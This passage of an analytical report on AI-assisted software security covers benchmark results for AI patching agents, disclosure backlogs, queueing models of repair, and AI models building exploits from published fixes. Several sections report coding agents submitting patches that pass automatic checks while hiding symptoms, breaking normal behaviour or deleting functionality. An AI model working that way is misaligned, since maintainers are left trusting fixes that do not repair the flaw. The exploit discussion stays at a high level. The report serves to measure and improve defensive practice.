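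Even this probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because the need to avoid alarms would also lower s. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly criticizes tests that measure only attacks, because they leave out whatever help defenders get from AI. However, a newer model might both raise s and lower c by needing fewer steps and making fewer mistakes.

A large attacker can also avoid the limit by attacking more companies. If it attacks 100 similar companies with the same defenses, it should get into about 17 of them. Its chance against any one company is no better than before, but it can accept failing against the other 83.

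## Writing a correct repair

A defender that has confirmed a flaw and judged it dangerous needs a patch that leaves the rest of the software working. A model can write one for a few dollars, but checking that the patch is correct costs much more.

### From a crash to a patch

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions and a virtual machine runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. In one case it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have read.

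To repair a flaw like this, the defender first has to reproduce it. The defender builds the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and lists the functions running at that moment (the *crash trace*). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a US government repair contest, reports that one flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid evidence of it.

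Next, the agent looks for the cause. In the mruby case, the crash trace points to the virtual machine, but the mistake is in the compiler, so the agent has to work backward through the code.

The agent then writes the change, rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, it uses the error message to try again. Building can take much of the available time. The contest's winning system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building the network analyzer Wireshark used most of that. The system failed to repair one Wireshark flaw that one of its agents could fix in the laboratory.

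Finally, a person reviews the patch. An agent's patch for mruby shows why this is necessary. It added a check where the program crashed to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the known attack, but a similar operation on arrays could still read the wrong memory. And if the first argument was a list, mruby treated it as the whole set of arguments and silently gave a wrong answer. The developers' patch corrected the count in the compiler.

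Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the automatic checks, and *correct* if it removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything. An agent should therefore be scored on both the share of flaws it repairs correctly and the share of its plausible patches that are correct. The lower the second share, the more carefully a person has to check the agent's work.

### DARPA's contest

The US defense research agency DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which experts had planted flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models. A patch earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two. Late submissions earned fewer points.

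The systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That was 86% and 68% of the 63 planted flaws, a total DARPA first gave as 70 and later corrected. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

According to Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models. The cost per successful task was about $152. A successful task could be a patch, proof of a flaw, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a correct grouping of related findings, so $152 is not the cost of a patch. Together, the teams produced 99 correct patches, many for the same flaws. Their total spending comes to about $3,600 per correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

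The table uses spending and scores from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Total spent | Spent on models | Score | Correct patches | Cost per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | $103,300 | $29,400 | 392.8 | 31 | $263 |
| Buttercup | $39,600 | $21,100 | 219.4 | 19 | $181 |
| RoboDuck | $31,800 | $11,500 | 210.7 | 20 | $151 |
| FuzzingBrain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 153.7 | 14 | $490 |
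| Artiphishell | $57,800 | $2,900 | 135.9 | 11 | $425 |
| BugBuster | $39,800 | $1,100 | 105.0 | 3 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 9.6 | 1 | $810 |

Total spending predicts the score poorly. FuzzingBrain cost almost twice as much as Buttercup but scored 30% less. Spending on models matches the ranking more closely, but that may be partly because systems that kept running had more chances to spend and to score.

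Atlantis spent 2.6 times as much as Buttercup and scored 1.8 times as many points. Much of its lead came from reliability, because Buttercup stopped working after the third of seven phases and RoboDuck after the fourth. Trail of Bits (2025), which built Buttercup, argues that Buttercup's low cost per point shows that good automated repair doesn't need massive infrastructure. Only 20 of RoboDuck's 63 counted patches were correct, and it would have placed second without the penalties for inaccurate submissions.

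General-purpose coding agents have since become better at repairing the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, a crashing input for each of the 63 planted flaws, and it repaired 33 correctly over three runs. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a similar test of ten combinations of agents and newer models. The best combination repaired about 45 flaws in a single run, and the weakest about 36. About 80% of the best combination's plausible patches were correct, compared with 62% for Claude Code with the 2025 model.

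### PatchBench

Memorization can inflate repair scores too. On an older set of 300 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3%, but 22% of its patches closely matched the developers' own. Across three agents, the average share of closely matching patches was 25%. The test also accepted any patch that stopped one known input from causing a crash.

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to avoid both problems. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose real fix lies outside the functions in the crash trace, so an agent can't find where the fix belongs just by reading the trace. They moved each flaw into the newest version of the project where it still worked, and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fitted. They prepared a reference patch for each task by hand. With these changes, they checked patches from three agents and found that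 at most 1.4% closely matched the reference.

Flaws are harder than average to repair when the fix lies outside the crash trace. *Prism*, a repair system described in a 2026 paper of the same name, fixed 13 of 21 such contest flaws and 64 of the other 71.

Each agent received the code, a crashing input, the sanitizer's report and commands to build and run the program. It had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task. (Atlantis runs four groups of agents at once, so it could spend $20.)

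The researchers then tested whether each patch fixed the flaw and preserved the program's normal behavior. They had fuzzed the flawed program for 20 minutes to collect other inputs that triggered the same flaw, usually a few dozen, and the patched program had to withstand all of them. It also had to process harmless inputs without new memory errors, give the same output as the program with the reference patch, and pass the project's own tests. A task counted as solved only if the patch passed every check.

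| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops the variants too | Keeps normal behavior | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
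| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Testing with the original input alone overstates success by a factor of 1.83. By that test, Codex would seem to have repaired 207 of the 213 flaws, but it solved only 126. Every agent failed the same 67 tasks.

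Some bad patches pass even the full set of checks. Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that had passed and found that 7.1% left the cause partly unrepaired.

The three contest systems did worse than the general-purpose agents using the same model. Shen and colleagues attribute Atlantis's result partly to its design, which predates today's models and uses fixed sequences of steps that leave some of its agents little room to explore. Buttercup often failed to find the relevant code, and RoboDuck sometimes ended a run too early. The comparison is encouraging for a small defender because OpenHands is open source and came within two tasks of Codex.

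### Where more money stops helping

Shen and colleagues also raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task for three of the agents. Codex's solve rate rose from 59.2% to 61.5% at $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code's rate rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and the rate for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 44.1% to 46.4%.

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised OpenHands's success rate from 42.3% to 58.2%, a gain nearly seven times as large as the one Codex got from the higher limit.

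Repeated attempts also soon stop helping. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the repair part of Atlantis, reports that most agents were gaining almost nothing by their fifth run. Over five runs each, the two best agents produced plausible patches for 84 of 92 contest flaws, and all five agents together produced them for 87.

The compute ratio therefore matters much less for writing patches than for finding flaws. A defender that can spend $5 on a flaw does almost as well as one that can spend $25, and an attacker with a thousand times more money can't use it to make the defender's patches worse. But the defender has to pay for each flaw it patches, so a large number of flaws can still strain a small budget.

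Further work on a patch may still help despite the plateau. At the $5 limit, Codex ran out of money on only about 14 tasks, and the higher limit let it solve five more. On the rest, it had already stopped by itself, usually with a patch that blocked the one crash it could test. The agents probably needed better tests more than bigger budgets. A defender could spend the extra money finding variants and giving them to the agent, but Shen and colleagues did not measure how much that would help.

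The tasks also begin with a known flaw and a working trigger, so they don't test whether a defender with less compute would find the flaw. They cover memory errors, which a sanitizer can detect, but not missing permission checks, which don't cause a crash. All eleven agents used closed models. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 might level off at a lower success rate, or need more attempts to level off.

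### How bad patches reveal themselves

A patch that only blocks a symptom usually changes code close to the crash. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 added a narrow check or made a similar local change near the crash. Kim, Min and colleagues describe an agent in the contest that caught the error from a faulty data reader and returned nothing, which stopped the crash but left the flaw in the data reader. A reviewer should be suspicious when a patch changes only the function that crashed, though the mistake is sometimes in that function.

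Variants expose many such patches. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex's patch enlarged one block of memory just before the program would have written past the end of that block, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values to other blocks. Across PatchBench, 20 minutes of fuzzing exposed weaknesses in 33 of the 207 Codex patches that had stopped the original crash. An attacker can run the same test on a published patch, and one with more compute can run it for much longer. The defender should at least find the variants that 20 minutes of fuzzing would expose.

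Other patches stop the attack but break the software. Claude Code rewrote a loop in Assimp, a library for reading 3D models. The change prevented a memory error but altered the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup removed a flaw from nDPI, which analyzes network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Comparing a patched program's outputs with those of a reference patch catches some of these mistakes that ordinary tests miss. Without that comparison, the average success rate on PatchBench would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, and every one was wrong. Outside a benchmark, the defender has no reference patch. It can compare the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs, but a correct patch may change some outputs on purpose,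 so a person has to judge the differences.

Team Atlanta sorted 145 plausible but wrong patches by hand. Of these, 55 changed normal behavior, 38 hid the symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Avoiding some mistakes required knowledge of the particular software. When patching a Wireshark flaw, for example, many agents relied on a packet length that the attacker could set.

Good tests seem to prevent many bad patches. Kim, Min and colleagues reviewed the patches Atlantis produced in the contest. Only 1 of the 28 patches for flaws the organizers had planted, which came with tests designed for them, was wrong. Of the 14 patches for other flaws, which had no such tests, 10 were wrong.

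Results for Python support the same conclusion. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 real flaws, each with a security test written by the project's developers and tests of normal behavior. OpenHands, using the older Claude Sonnet 4, repaired 41 correctly at an average cost of $1.32 per flaw. The same model without an agent's tools repaired four. Across all six systems, 119 patches passed the security test, but 15 of those failed the tests of normal behavior. Of the 104 that passed both, 98 (94%) were correct. This is well above Team Atlanta's 80%, but the agents in the Python study could run the tests and were told which lines the developers had changed.

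A defender without good tests can also ask several agents for patches and have a model choose among them. Team Atlanta tried this with three to ten candidates per flaw. On flaws where at least one agent had produced a plausible but wrong patch, this gave more correct patches than the best single agent at almost every number of candidates, and tied with it at the others. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more didn't reliably help.

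### The bill for 100 flaws

PatchBench's 2,343 attempts cost about $6,500, or $2.77 each, so one attempt at each of 100 confirmed flaws would cost about $277. If the defender did as well as Codex did on PatchBench, it would have about 68 plausible patches after testing for variants, memory errors and failures in the project's own tests. About 55 of those would be correct.

The review time comes from Zhang and colleagues, who spent two person-weeks checking at least 110 plausible patches for the contest flaws. At 40 hours a week, that is up to 44 minutes per patch. The table uses assumed rates of $100 an hour for reviewers and $1 an hour for a fuzzing machine.

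| Item | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, one attempt per flaw | 100 attempts | $277 |
| Fuzzing for variants | 33 hours | $33 |
| Human review | 68 patches, 50 hours | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$5,310** |

Each correct patch would cost about $97, and 94% of that would pay reviewers. If the defender spent ten times as much on the model, the total would rise by about half, and people would still have to review the patches. A volunteer project may find it harder to get 50 hours of review than $310 for computing.

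The agent would leave about 45 flaws without a correct patch. If a programmer needed a day to fix each one, the work would take 360 hours and cost $36,000, nearly seven times as much as everything in the table combined. PatchBench's tasks are unusually hard, though. At the 71% success rate of the best agents on the contest flaws, 29 would remain, and fixing them would cost about $23,000. A better model could save the defender more of that work than a larger budget for the same model.

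## Clearing the backlog and getting fixes installed

A correct patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed there. An attacker's extra compute can't slow down the steps between writing a patch and installing it. The defender can use tokens to speed up some of those steps, but much of the waiting is in steps where tokens don't help.

### From a report to an installed update

*Triage* means deciding whether a report describes a real security problem and how urgent it is. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, estimates that each report may take hours to days to evaluate. Some reports describe no vulnerability. For example, a program's ability to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability if only someone with full control of the machine can run the program.

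A model can reproduce a crash, merge duplicates and trace how outside input reaches the faulty code, so using tokens for this work can shorten triage. But people are still the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Six outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and it says this human review limits how fast it can go.

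A model can write a patch quickly, but a person still has to approve it. Projects also often test a new version with volunteers before releasing it to everyone. If a bug appears only after several days of normal use, having more servers won't help the maintainers find it sooner.

Installing fixes adds more delay. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives the schedule for Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations and is probably faster than most. A patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices, and the service doesn't force a restart until day 11. Industrial control systems and medical devices can take much longer, because many have fixed maintenance windows or accept software only from their manufacturer.

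| Stage | What tokens can shorten | What they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Reproducing the flaw, merging duplicates | Deciding how much it matters to users |
| Repair and review | Writing the patch, searching for variants | Waiting for a person's approval |
| Release | Building the software, writing tests | Trials with early users, agreement with other vendors |
| Installation | Checking compatibility, planning the order of updates | Restarts and maintenance windows |
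| Devices that nobody updates | Finding them on the network | Getting a fix the manufacturer never issued |

### Reports are outrunning repairs

Maintainers have fallen far behind in patching the flaws that Anthropic's models find, according to the company's public dashboard. By November 2, 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws in a year. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, 3,225 of them without outside review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws.

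*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's figures for May 22. We can calculate rates by comparing these with later figures.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Average change per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

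At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear this backlog, even if no further reports arrived. This estimate is too pessimistic in some ways, because many of the reports were recent, some of the unchecked ones will be mistakes, and maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, 61% of the flaws reported by then would still have been open more than five months later.

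The dashboard also understates the problem, because roughly 28,000 candidates had gone to neither outside reviewers nor maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company considers maintainers' existing workload when deciding whom to contact, but an attacker with a similar model doesn't have to wait for maintainers to catch up.

Z.ai's disclosure ledger, *披露账本* (2026), is weaker evidence. In mid-August it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. Only 53 were public. An article from that month, also titled *GLM-5.3*, describes the other 2,383 as under embargo, meaning their details were still secret. Maintainers may have already repaired some of them, so at most 2,383 were unrepaired. Z.ai had also only just opened the ledger, and outside teams had submitted many of the entries, including 56% from one company, Clouditera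 Security.

The average flaw in the ledger had been in the code for 26.6 years before anyone found it, and the oldest dated from 1981. Many of the current reports therefore seem to come from old mistakes. According to Axios, Z.ai has also offered to scan maintainers' code for them, so more reports are likely.

Maintainers describe the same increase in reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, mostly because of worthless AI-written reports. In early 2026 the list was getting five to ten a day, but now most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

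Tarreau also saw duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. By May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of them, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Duplicates waste time, but if two people have independently found a flaw with AI tools, an attacker probably can too, so that flaw should move up the queue.

The data-transfer tool curl at first had a different problem, too many invalid bug reports. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* says that the share of valid reports to its bug bounty program fell from above 15% to below 5%, and that lead developer Daniel Stenberg shut the program down in January. The junk reports stopped once there were no rewards, but Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* says that submissions then rose, and that a larger share described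 real flaws than in 2024. Stenberg expected this "avalanche" of good reports to make the overload worse.

A well-staffed project can handle many more vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla later fixed, in a single release, 271 vulnerabilities that a stronger model had found. That is about half as many as all 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard together patched between May and November.

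### When more searching means fewer repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the backlog as a queue. Undiscovered flaws sit in one pool, and reported flaws wait for repair in another:

change in undiscovered flaws = introduced − discovered − removed by other means

change in backlog = actionable reports − repairs

A report is actionable if it describes a flaw that someone should fix. The team can repair at most μ flaws per week. If actionable reports arrive at an average rate a, the backlog stays under control in the long run only if

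a < μ

AI multiplies the rate of flaw discovery by a factor k. If the software no longer changes, a larger k brings a burst of reports that ends when the flaws run out. If programmers keep adding flaws, reports keep coming, but over the long run nobody can find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. A team that can repair flaws faster than it creates them will therefore catch up eventually, however large k is, though it may have to work through decades of old flaws first.

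Tarreau hoped this was happening in the kernel, with people now reporting bugs faster than programmers write them. In *Significant raise of reports*, a reply on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) added that new code would have to get the same AI scrutiny before it goes in, or the project would keep adding bugs to the pool. Nobody knows how long the burst will last. Lambert expects the number of disclosed vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

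Overload can also make each repair less useful. In Faghani's model, the quality of triage falls once reports exceed the team's capacity to assess them, so dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. With one choice of settings, triage quality would fall by half if the team received twice as many reports as it could handle.

Attackers' use of AI also lengthens the time they have to exploit a flaw before it is repaired. If a repair takes 40 days and developing an exploit takes 30, attackers have ten days to use it. Cutting the development time to one day gives them 39. A further thousandfold speed-up adds only about one more day.

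Faster discovery can reduce the number of repairs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project has 80 hours of maintainers' time a week. Each report takes four hours to evaluate, each repair takes six, and every report describes a real flaw. The maintainers evaluate every report and spend any remaining time on repairs.

| Reports per week | Hours spent on triage | Repairs per week | Repairs in a year | Backlog after a year |
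| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 260 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 416 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 6.7 | 347 | 173 |
| 15 | 60 | 3.3 | 173 | 607 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1,040 |

The project is safest at eight reports a week. Each report beyond that takes time away from repairs, and at 20 a week the maintainers repair nothing. They could avoid this by evaluating only eight a week and leaving the rest unopened, preferably after a model has sorted the reports by how easily it can exploit the flaws they describe.

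Tokens help more if they save the maintainers' time. If a model cut evaluation to one hour and repair to three, including human review, the same people could handle 20 flaws a week. Spending those tokens on finding flaws faster would have added to the backlog.

Real reports arrive in bursts, so a team also needs spare capacity. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and repair times, the average wait is

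wait = 1 / (μ − a)

A team that can repair ten flaws a week and receives eight reports a week will have four flaws open on average, each for an average of half a week. At 9.5 reports a week, those averages rise to 19 flaws and two weeks.

Faghani's model omits flaws that only the attacker has found, which matter a great deal between rivals with the same AI model. In the model, only flaws in the backlog add to the risk, so an unreported flaw is harmless until the defender finds it. A defender who stopped searching would therefore look safer in the model, even though the flaws known only to the attacker remained. The defender should limit how much work its searches create for maintainers, which doesn't require finding fewer flaws.

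The simulations also use synthetic networks of 260 systems, so they illustrate the model but don't measure real risk. Faghani writes in the abstract that in networks with a few highly connected hubs, separating systems from one another can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair alone. But the paper's results for such a network favor faster repair. With discovery eight times faster, the final risk score was 0.66 after doubling repair capacity and 0.83 after weakening the connections by 60%. Doing both lowered it only to 0.62.

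### Adding attackers to the queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when somebody patches or exploits it, and attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. To represent AI, the study speeds up parts of the process fourfold.

| Case | New flaws | Patching capacity | Successful exploits | Share of flaws exploited |
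| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

When both sides speed up equally, attackers exploit the same share of flaws as before, but four times as many in the same amount of time. When only attackers speed up, the number exploited in that time rises more than sixfold.

The figures for exploited flaws look a little low. In a stable queue, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive, either patched or exploited. If five arrive and maintainers can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5. The same calculation gives at least 10 with AI on both sides and 17.5 with AI for attackers only. The ranking of the three cases stays the same.

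The result depends more on the assumption that AI also quadruples the arrival of new flaws. That could happen if programmers use AI to write more code and make mistakes at the old rate. It could also happen temporarily while AI uncovers old flaws. If new flaws kept arriving at five per unit of time while patching capacity rose to 10, maintainers would easily keep up and successful exploits would be rare, even with faster attackers.

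Spare capacity also has a large effect here. In another of the study's examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. A defender with the capacity to patch 100 suffers 6.79 successful exploits, and doubling that capacity cuts the number to 0.29.

Yun and colleagues also examined 4,410 flaws that Google's fuzzing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than a simple random model would predict. A project can therefore have a short average repair time and still leave a few flaws open to attackers for years.

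### Exploits for updates that hadn't shipped

In the Firefox experiment described at the beginning, Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with few resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 received a Firefox release, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day of the release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users. It then had to decide without help which code changes repaired security flaws and which flaws to use. The model recognized the security fixes even though Mozilla had described them as ordinary improvements.

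An attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. The model succeeded against all six releases, from 156.0 to 158.0.1.

The attacks worked on all six releases, but the releases share most of their code and came out within six weeks, so they are not six independent tests. The attacks on the most recent releases also relied on the zero-day that Mozilla has since fixed, so attacks on later versions might succeed less often.

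The price of about $1,000 per release also excludes startup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, which included building a realistic offline test environment and trying out approaches. They spent about as much on Chrome without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have worked.

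Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried something similar with the closed model Mythos Preview. They gave it 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour. The researchers ran the engine by itself, which is an easier target than the whole browser. Half of these fixes had been public for at least 19 days before the release that delivered them.

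### What a $1,000 exploit does to the compute ratio

If an attack costs about $1,000, an attacker with that much money can carry it out however large the defender's budget is. Suppose a hospital spends $50,000 a month running the shared model to search for flaws. An attacker who spends $1,000 turning the newest Firefox fix into an attack has a fiftieth of the hospital's budget (r = 0.02) and can still get into any of its browsers that haven't installed the fix.

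More money soon stops helping an attacker much against the same release. If a $1,000 attempt works half the time, an attacker with $3,000 succeeds 88% of the time and one with $10,000 succeeds 99.9% of the time. Spending another $990,000 would add less than 0.1 percentage points. It wouldn't save much time either, because each attempt still takes at least half a day.

Repeated trials by Xiao and colleagues show that some flaws are already close to this limit. They gave three Claude models 50 attempts to turn each of the 18 Firefox fixes into a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of them, so an attacker would have gained nothing from attempts after the first. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were that reliable on only one. Extra attempts therefore help less as the shared model improves.

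The set-up cost affects who can attack more than it affects the ratio. An attacker starting from nothing might spend $100,000 on preparation, then $52,000 a year attacking a new release every week. Many criminal groups could afford that, but a teenager working alone could not. The barrier would fall if somebody published a working set-up.

A large budget still matters for harder targets such as Chrome, where $100,000 wasn't enough and nobody knows how much would be. It also lets an attacker cover more software. Studying the latest fixes in 100 products every week, at $1,000 per product, would cost $5.2 million a year. An organization that uses all 100 would then have to worry about every update, whereas a small attacker might threaten only the few most popular products.

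### How quickly attacks begin

Attackers used to take weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix was published. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in a US government catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also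 found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

Half of the flaws in Rapid7's data had therefore reached the catalog within five days, before even a fast service like Windows Autopatch would have delivered a fix to 90% of its devices. The attacks must have started earlier, since officials list a flaw only after evidence of exploitation. But the figures cover only exploited flaws, and most published flaws are never exploited. The figures also describe 2025, before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

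Closed software gives defenders little extra time. Xiao and colleagues had Mythos Preview study 21 fixes to the Windows kernel without the source code, using only the compiled programs and other public information. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. They estimate that it would have finished all eight before any device on the Autopatch schedule had received the update.

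Those results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates to install first. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely. Mythos Preview could trigger a crash with 13 of those 14, and it used one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" to gain full control. The ratings were designed with human attackers in mind, so defenders who rely on them may put off fixing flaws that a model can exploit.

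The attacker also needs time to find targets and deliver the exploit, but a defender can't count on how much.

### Comparing the remedies

Shorter release cycles reduce the time between a public fix and the update that contains it. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random moment and goes into the next scheduled release. If releases are T days apart and an exploit takes d days to build, with d less than T, the average time during which an attacker has an exploit and users have no update is

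exposure before release = (T − d)² / 2T

| Time between releases | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours | Exploit is immediate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 days | 12.1 days | 13.5 days | 14 days |
| 7 days | 1.8 days | 3.0 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 0 | 0.1 days | 0.5 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts the exposure by 75% or more in every column. If an attacker had enough compute to produce exploits immediately, exposure under weekly releases would rise from 1.8 days to 3.5, an increase much smaller than the reduction from changing the schedule. In practice, many fixes wait through a testing period and miss the next release, so maintainers also have to move them from test versions to public releases more quickly.

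Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly, but Ament and colleagues warn that this may still be too slow, since their exploits took less than two days. Daily releases would leave less time for testing. A volunteer project with one maintainer may not be able to release weekly, and customers who have to approve each update may not want releases that often.

Hiding a fix until its release could eliminate the exposure in the table. The Firefox experiment suggests that the code itself has to stay private, because vague descriptions didn't fool the model. This is harder in an open-source project, where outside contributors help review and test changes and other organizations distribute the software. Any of them could leak the code, as the early release of the PHP fix showed.

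Even a rumor about an undisclosed flaw can be enough to reveal it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who needed only a rough idea of a flaw for AI agents to find the exploit before the public patch was available. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that embargoes now offer less protection and that projects need to patch and release faster. Secrecy is therefore most useful for a few days while the maintainers prepare a release. Delaying that work gives others more time to find the same flaw.

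Hiding the fix also gives no protection once the update is out. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, as Mythos Preview did with Windows, and every machine without the update remains exposed.

Automatic updates shorten that last stage. Firefox, for example, downloads updates in the background and installs them when the browser restarts. For an organization that runs other people's software, this is often the most useful of the three remedies because it doesn't require maintainers to change how they work. The main risk is that a faulty update can break many machines at once, so services such as Autopatch spread installation over several days. An organization could shorten the delay for browsers and other programs that handle untrusted content, and keep a longer trial period for systems that would be hard to restore.

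The three remedies work best together. If maintainers keep a fix private until release, ship it within days and install it automatically, the attacker has to work from the released update and build an exploit before most users restart. Ament and colleagues also advise maintainers not to release fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

Stronger protections can also make a published fix less useful to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving important components to programming languages that prevent memory errors. Such changes take much longer than a release cycle, but they can stop whole groups of exploits even when the maintainers haven't found the individual flaws.

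None of this helps a medical scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Its owner can replace it, disconnect it or limit which machines can reach it. If it has to stay on the network, the owner also needs to notice when somebody breaks in.

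## Monitoring for intrusions with a smaller budget

Patches don't protect a defender from flaws that only the attacker has found, so it also has to catch intruders after they get in.

### From an alert to containment

Monitoring usually starts with alerts, which are warnings from detection software that something looks unusual. Nearly all are harmless. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real monitoring center where only 0.01% of network alerts came from attacks. A model can read each alert, check it against other records and pass on the few that look serious.

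The next step is to query the telemetry. In one of the study's examples, based on a 2019 attack by the hacking group APT27, an agent started with a suspicious web request. It followed the sender's address to a later request for an unfamiliar page, and found that the web server's software had created that page. It then used process records to find two programs that ran afterwards, one of which had connected to an outside address. The agent put these events in order and cited the log records behind them.

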